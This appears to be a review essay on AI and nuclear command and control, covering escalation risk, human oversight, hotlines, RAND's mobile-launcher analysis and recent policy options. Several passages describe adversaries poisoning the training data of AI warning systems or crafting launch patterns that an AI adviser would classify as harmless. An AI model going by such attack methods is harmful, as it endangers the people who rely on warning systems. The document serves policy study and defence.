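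### How a conventional war could become nuclear

In *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, Daryl Press (2019) describes how ordinary military operations could frighten a nuclear-armed state into escalating, even without a false alarm. Since 1991 the United States has opened almost every major campaign by attacking the enemy's radars, communications and leaders. This has worked very well against countries without nuclear weapons.

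The same strikes could damage NC3 if used against a nuclear power. Many states share sensors, links or command systems between their nuclear and conventional forces, a practice called entanglement, so an attack meant to blind air defences might also weaken nuclear warning. American intelligence might mistake a nuclear facility for a conventional one, or the strikes might kill commanders who have a role in nuclear decisions. Hayes and colleagues describe one such scenario, which begins with cyber operations and attacks on satellites, followed by conventional strikes.

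Even limited damage to a country's warning and communications could look like the start of a disarming strike, because an attacker planning to destroy its nuclear forces would want to delay those systems for long enough to hit its missiles. Leaders who fear losing their weapons may put them on higher alert, move them out of their bases, or give field commanders permission to fire. Each step makes the weapons harder to destroy but increases the risk of an accident or unauthorised launch. The other side may also see it as preparation for a nuclear attack, and so have a reason to strike first.

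Such a war would also make any alarm harder to judge. In the crisis example, if two independent detectors both report an attack, the chance that they are wrong is about 1 in 10,000. If the fighting has destroyed one of them and the other reports an attack, the chance that it is wrong is about 1 in 11. If damage has also raised the surviving detector's false alarm rate to 1 in 100, an alarm is as likely to be false as true.

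Press expects the problem to be worst for countries that rely on nuclear weapons to offset an enemy's stronger conventional forces, such as Pakistan, North Korea and Russia. These countries need to follow the battle, keep track of their surviving weapons, order a limited strike, judge its effects and then negotiate. Even modest damage to NC3 could make this plan impossible. Press would be surprised if a major war in Korea did not become nuclear, but rates the risk lower in the Baltic. These are judgments about wars that have not happened, and leaders who understood the danger might limit their attacks.

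Accurate missiles, shared communications, American methods of warfare and ambitious nuclear plans would create most of this path without AI. AI appears in Press's paper only as the last of six trends in sensing, where it helps to sort data and identify targets. Its effect could still be serious, because mobile missiles and submarines survive by being hard to find. A state that believes, rightly or wrongly, that its enemy's AI can track them has more reason to fear a first strike.

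The less familiar risk is on the defender's side. If some sensors are destroyed and others jammed, a machine-learning program that combines warning data may encounter conditions it wasn't trained on, but its output may still look as confident as usual.

### Keeping a human in the loop

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not binding. It would rule out the system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, but would allow an automated warning system like Russia's, because a person would still make the final decision.

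In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, retired US lieutenant general Jack Shanahan (2025) welcomes the agreement but thinks it distracts from a harder problem. AI in intelligence analysis, conventional weapons and ordinary office software could influence a nuclear decision without being part of NC3. An error in one program might spread to several others, and leaders might not know that AI had shaped what they were reading. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

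Shanahan also writes that there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Yet he quotes STRATCOM's promise to Congress to use AI to speed up decision-making. The two statements are consistent only if "directly" excludes decision support, and much of the influence he worries about would occur there.

NTI's advisers were similarly concerned that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient" when technology can corrupt the information people rely on. Some specialists Shaw and colleagues interviewed feared "good decisions based on bad information". An adversary might tamper with data or send a leader fake audio of a trusted adviser. The study reports a range of opinions without claiming consensus, and it does not measure how likely such an attack is to succeed. It also lists more reliable warning among the possible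 benefits of new technology.

The Bayes example suggests that a human check can add a great deal when the person has the separate sensor readings, some knowledge of the political situation and enough time to compare them. An officer with Petrov's title who saw only the program's conclusion would be like a second detector that repeats the first one's errors, so his signature would add almost nothing.

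Governments have sometimes used wording that comes closer to this. In a 2022 United Nations paper, Britain, France and the United States promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning stage, although the paper does not mention AI. The US State Department included similar language in a draft declaration on military AI, but the published version does not refer to nuclear weapons.

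## The recommendations, and how RAND and SIPRI saw the same risks

The Stanford workshop's proposals mostly try to give humans more time and better information, which a promise to keep them in control does not provide. None of the proposals is specific to AI. The conveners put a few in their executive summary and report others as suggestions from participants. The rest come from the talk Hayes gave before the discussion began.

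### What the workshop proposed

Hayes and colleagues are cautious even in the executive summary, where they write that NC3 systems "may need to be simplified" to avoid accidents, especially in a crisis. Some participants thought engineers could build radically simpler systems that would still let a president reach the forces during a nuclear attack. Officials would have to aim for simplicity when they write the requirements, because the complexity is already in the design by the time they buy equipment. But Hayes and colleagues leave each country to work out what simplicity means, so the advice is hard to apply.

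They predict that a rethink of NC3 would give launch under attack a lower priority, but they do not tell any government to give it up. Paul Davis, a RAND researcher who wrote one of the workshop papers, was more direct. The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020), which reports on a follow-up workshop, summarises his view that short decision times are primarily a policy choice and that states could agree in advance to relax their launch-on-warning postures.

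The executive summary is firmest about sole authority, which lets one leader order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. Hayes and colleagues say this needs immediate attention, citing past near misses and anecdotes about irrational commanders. One suggestion was a countersigning rule, perhaps adapted from France, in which the president would hold half the codes and other senior figures would have to take part. Others objected that each extra person slows the decision and may leave it to less rational people. Workshop participants found no clearly preferable arrangement. Some worried less about a mad commander than an ill-informed one, and a second signature would help little if both people had read the same faulty assessment.

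Participants also suggested a "worst practice guide", a shared record of errors, accidents and insider threats from which operators in every nuclear state could learn. Hayes and colleagues suspect that the known near misses are only a fraction of the total. Their example, which studies of near misses never list, is a crisis in Korea in August 1976 over the trimming of a tree that blocked a patrol's view. They write that President Ford in effect allowed a field commander to resume the Korean War, possibly with tactical nuclear weapons, if North Korea interfered. A fuller record would also help people who test AI, since they have few real crises to test it on.

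Regular contact between presidents, defence officials and nuclear commanders would help each side interpret the other's actions when information is unreliable. By 2019 this contact had almost broken down between the United States and Russia. Participants also considered sharing permissive action links, which keep a weapon locked until someone enters the right code. American attempts to share them with Moscow had failed, and Pakistan had turned down an offer of help because accepting it might reveal Pakistan's weapon designs.

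In the opening talk, Hayes also raised the possibility of better hotlines, a common vocabulary, and an impartial source of information on the status of nuclear weapons to counter false reports on social media. Another possibility was a multilateral code of conduct to spread common standards and good practice, modeled on a 2002 code on missile proliferation that 138 states had joined. In its conclusions, the workshop asked what norms states might develop but did not adopt the code.

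### The CATALINK hotline

The hotline idea progressed furthest. Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google, presented an early version at the January 2019 workshop, and participants developed it at a second meeting at Stanford that October. The resulting proposal, CATALINK, takes its name from "cataclysm" and "link". Each leader would have a Puck, a small computer that only encrypts, sends and receives short messages. A relay network would carry the messages by whatever route still worked, such as satellite, fibre-optic cable, radio or a chain of ships. The network would transmit encrypted traffic constantly, so an eavesdropper could not tell when leaders had started to talk.

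Adversaries would have to trust the same device, so the designers proposed to publish everything, including the processor design. A government suspicious of foreign chips could then make its own. Users would exchange encryption keys in person before any crisis. The core of the operating system has a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification. This is close to the assurance Leveson wanted for NC3, although such a proof cannot show that the specification is right.

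The designers estimated that a Puck prototype would take a year and cost $10–12 million, and that the network would cost roughly $20 million more over two years. Speed is a bigger problem than cost. Starting the device, sending a message and having the other side read it would take about ten minutes at best, so a question and its answer would take about 20. That is most of a Russian missile's flight time, so a president relying on launch under attack might have to decide before the reply arrived. Messages translated in advance could shorten the exchange, but CATALINK would be most useful before any launch, or between leaders willing to wait.

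One of the October workshop's fictional scenarios shows how such a hotline might help during an AI failure. A NATO aircraft accidentally fires missiles at Russian forces in Kaliningrad. An American warning system that uses AI then reports a rising probability of a Russian counterattack, but its engineers cannot explain why. A private company suggests that Russian hackers may have corrupted the system's training data long before. Officers suspect a false alarm but have no established way to ask the Russians.

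CATALINK would let leaders ask and would confirm who was replying, but not whether the reply was true. Leaders might also hesitate to call first because the call could look weak, as happens in another of the scenarios. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) still refers to CATALINK as a concept to build on.

### How the Institute for Security and Technology changed its emphasis

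Technology for Global Security kept working on AI after it became the Institute for Security and Technology. In February 2023 it published a report on AI in NC3 and possible confidence-building measures. In April 2025 it held a workshop in Washington for more than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society. The institute's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* describes the four imaginary worlds they discussed.

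The worlds vary in how much AI the nuclear states use and how well they have agreed to limit it. In one, AI is deeply embedded in NC3, but the world is stable because near misses have frightened governments into agreeing on rules, including a ban on AI that recommends changes to nuclear target lists. In another, states use as much AI without any rules, and decision times shrink. A third world is stable because states keep AI to supporting roles, though it may be spreading unnoticed into intelligence filtering. In the last, the United States and China hold back on AI while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea do not. The designers thus assumed that agreed rules matter more for stability than the amount of AI, an assumption the exercise did not test.

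Mishra and Reiner wrote their September 2025 primer as background for the same workshop. Reiner had also co-written the Synthesis Report, but the two differ greatly in tone. In 2019 the conveners stressed hype and untested technology. In the primer, Mishra and Reiner treat more AI in NC3 as certain and expect that within four or five years military leaders will have systems that generate and compare courses of action in seconds.

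Mishra and Reiner still list serious weaknesses. Engineers do not know how to make AI reliably resistant to deception or its reasoning truly trustworthy, and military training data are scarce. But in their primer they treat these weaknesses as possible causes of delay in adoption, whereas the workshop participants treated similar ones as reasons for caution. They also count "compressed decision cycles" among the likely military advantages, while the 2019 participants wanted to give leaders more time. The documents' different purposes explain part of the contrast, since a technical primer has less reason to recommend restraint. Mishra and Reiner do expect humans to keep control of critical decisions, and they leave open what responsible oversight of more autonomous systems would involve.

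### RAND on hidden missiles

A year before the Synthesis Report, two RAND researchers had examined the subject, focusing on the weapons. Geist and Lohn (2018) looked ahead to 2040 in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, drawing on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants from fields including nuclear security and AI research. In their April 2018 magazine article *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, Lohn and Geist (2018) wrote that AI might make nuclear war more likely without ever controlling a weapon.

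Their main example is the mobile missile launcher. Accurate weapons can destroy a missile in a fixed silo, so Russia and China also put missiles on vehicles that keep moving. If an attacker could find and destroy all of a country's surviving weapons, it could hope to escape retaliation. AI might help an attacker find the launchers by recognising them in images and combining data from many sensors.

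But a launcher can drive away while the attacking weapon is in flight. At 30 kilometres an hour, for example, it could be anywhere within an area of about 79 square kilometres after ten minutes, but only about 3 square kilometres after two. RAND modelled this in more detail and found that an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads, or five of 100 kilotons, to cover one launcher after a ten-minute flight. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could do the same, and at very short range even conventional weapons might work.

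AI alone would not make a disarming strike easy. The attacker would also have to move weapons close to the launchers, which would alarm the other side, and the opportunity might last only minutes. Geist and Lohn suggest that states could make a verified agreement to keep such weapons a certain distance away, which would not require inspecting software.

Geist and Lohn's warning holds even if the strike would fail. A government that fears its missiles are visible may build more of them, prepare to launch on warning, or strike first in a crisis. They see signs of this in Russia, which had returned to building large silo-based missiles and was developing Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater drone meant to evade American defences. Russia was also worried about American missile defence and accurate conventional weapons, so these programmes are only partial evidence about AI.

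The workshop participants disagreed about whether AI would find the launchers. A group made up mostly of nuclear specialists thought it could. Another group included an expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce fakes that another cannot detect. This group thought states could use similar methods to hide their launchers. A government that trusted such deception might feel calmer, but one that believed it could fool the other side's warning system might be tempted to attack.

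### The trusted adviser

Geist and Lohn also considered AI that advises leaders during a crisis. They thought that by 2040 it might play parts of military wargames better than any human, and that leaders who had seen this might value its advice at least as highly as their staff's. Wargames are simulations, so winning them would not justify that trust, though Geist and Lohn pointed out that human advisers have no experience of a nuclear exchange either.

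An adversary would also have reason to mislead the adviser. It could corrupt the training data, or look for a pattern of launches that the AI would classify as harmless while missiles were already on their way. It might find such a pattern without access to the system. Even a mistaken belief that it had found one could encourage it to attack.

Much of the technology has arrived early. According to Mishra and Reiner, companies were using groups of AI agents by 2025 to generate scenarios and recommendations for executives. There is no public evidence that any nuclear leader has a comparable system to advise on launch decisions.

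Geist and Lohn give more space to AI's benefits than the Synthesis Report does. Better intelligence could make it harder to prepare an attack in secret, and more reliable warning could reduce the chance of retaliating after a false alarm. Their participants expected the greatest danger just after AI gains a new capability, before its users understand its limits. Later systems might make fewer mistakes than people. One optimistic proposal was to give the adversary a copy of the advisory algorithm, so that it would know which actions risked escalation. But the adversary could then provoke as far as the algorithm showed was safe, or study it for weaknesses.

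### SIPRI on immature technology

SIPRI published the first volume of its study in the same month as the Synthesis Report. The volume, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019), collected the views of 14 experts from Europe, Russia and the United States, most of them developed from talks at a Stockholm workshop in May 2018. SIPRI also held workshops in Beijing and Colombo, planned two more volumes on East and South Asia, and ended the project with a report in June 2020.

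The contributors to the first volume broadly agreed that the main danger was that armed forces would overlook the weaknesses of current AI. A system might fail badly in conditions only slightly different from those it was trained on, or an adversary might defeat it by fooling its sensors with a simple trick. Some contributors feared that states would lower their safety and reliability standards to keep up with rivals.

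Like Geist and Lohn, Boulanin argues that perceptions of AI matter, adding that AI's military value is hard to judge from outside because it is software. A government that overestimated a rival's AI might respond by changing its nuclear doctrine or deploying untested technology.

Several contributors thought AI mostly worsened existing risks, so existing remedies could help, including no-first-use policies, lower alert levels and more openness. Newer proposals included a legally binding agreement on human control of launch decisions and a commitment not to use AI to interfere with another state's command systems. Both would be hard to verify, for the same reason that AI capabilities are hard to judge.

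| | Hayes and colleagues | Geist and Lohn | Boulanin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method | Two-day workshop and 29 specialist papers | Three workshops and a RAND model of attacks on mobile launchers | Essays by 14 experts, most based on workshop talks |
| Scope | NC3 worldwide, with AI as one of several technologies | AI and nuclear war up to 2040 | Machine learning and autonomy in nuclear forces, from Euro-Atlantic perspectives |
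| Main route to nuclear use | False warning, error or damage to command systems in a crisis | Fear of losing retaliatory forces, or misplaced trust in AI advice | Failure of immature AI, or a mistaken view of a rival's AI |
| AI's benefits | Possible gains in warning and analysis, with a caution about hype | Better warning and intelligence, and eventually fewer errors than people make | Major improvements in many areas, if users understand the limits |
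| Remedies | Simpler systems, less reliance on launch under attack, checks on leaders, more contact | Limits on nearby weapons, adversarial testing, early coordination between states | Lower alert levels, transparency, agreements on human control |

### Command systems or the survival of the missiles

The main difference is in what would push a leader towards nuclear use. Most of the Stanford discussion was about the danger that a command system would mislead its users or fail them. In Geist and Lohn's launcher case, the leader could fear losing the country's missiles in the next hour even if the warning system worked perfectly.

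Press's workshop paper covers threats to nuclear forces, while Geist and Lohn's adviser is a problem of command. This difference of emphasis affects the choice of remedy. Simpler software would not reassure a government that thinks its launchers are visible, and keeping cruise missiles away from those launchers would not prevent a false alarm.

The evidence for the two dangers also differs in kind. Warning systems have produced false alarms, including the one Petrov faced in 1983. Geist and Lohn cite no crisis in which fear of AI tracking nearly caused a launch, but they do have a model of the attack and some evidence that Russia's fear for the survival of its forces has influenced its choice of weapons.

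Launch under attack connects these dangers. A government has less reason to act on an alarm if it expects its forces to survive an attack. The United States has submarines that are hard to find, so it could probably relax its posture without first solving the problem of mobile launchers. Russia and China rely more on mobile launchers and may be less willing to follow if they believe that American AI can track those launchers. The Stanford participants' prediction about launch under attack therefore depends partly on the problem that Geist and Lohn describe.

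### The remedies specialists now propose

In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, held a roundtable in Washington for more than 60 people. The Federation then drew up five policy options, which individual participants do not necessarily endorse:

- Set explicit limits on AI in nuclear decisions, including a ban on AI launch authority.
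- Create a special testing regime that covers false alarms, deliberate deception, and how people and AI perform together.
- Start with lower-risk uses such as maintenance, and require a new review before any tool moves into a more sensitive role.
- Improve the exchange of information between AI developers, nuclear operators and government, including reports of incidents.
- Build international norms gradually instead of waiting for one comprehensive institution.

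These five options are much more specific to AI than the 2019 proposals. They leave out launch under attack and sole authority, which the Stanford conveners stressed. The Federation acknowledges that AI might expose hidden forces and so encourage early use, but none of the options directly limits the sensors or weapons involved.

The roundtable did share the earlier workshop's concern about time. One panelist argued that slow responses can calm a crisis because they leave time for diplomacy. The Federation contrasts this view with the Pentagon's "AI-First" strategy of January 2026, which treats the adoption of military AI as a race.

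Participants also wanted AI companies to set voluntary limits, such as refusing to let their systems hold launch authority. The Federation cites Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as a warning about what happens when industry and government disagree. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The dispute suggests that the government may penalize a company for setting limits it rejects, though this case was not about nuclear launch.

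In one of two background papers for the roundtable, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wants to extend the programme that vets Americans who work with nuclear weapons. Panda cites public reports of people whose behaviour changed after they interacted with AI, a risk that tests of the software alone would miss.

Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, is more favourable to using AI in warning systems. Long thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with the risk from the present semi-automated system, but gives no figures. Long also describes how AI could gradually come to advise an American president, starting from the Black Book, the paper binder that helps the president make a nuclear decision. Officials could put the same pages on a tablet, add links to databases, have the software predict what the president wants to know, and finally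 have it recommend a course of action. Each change might seem reasonable, but Long expects each to add risk. A ban on giving AI the authority to launch weapons would permit all of these changes, so the Federation's proposal to review tools before they take on more sensitive roles would matter more here.
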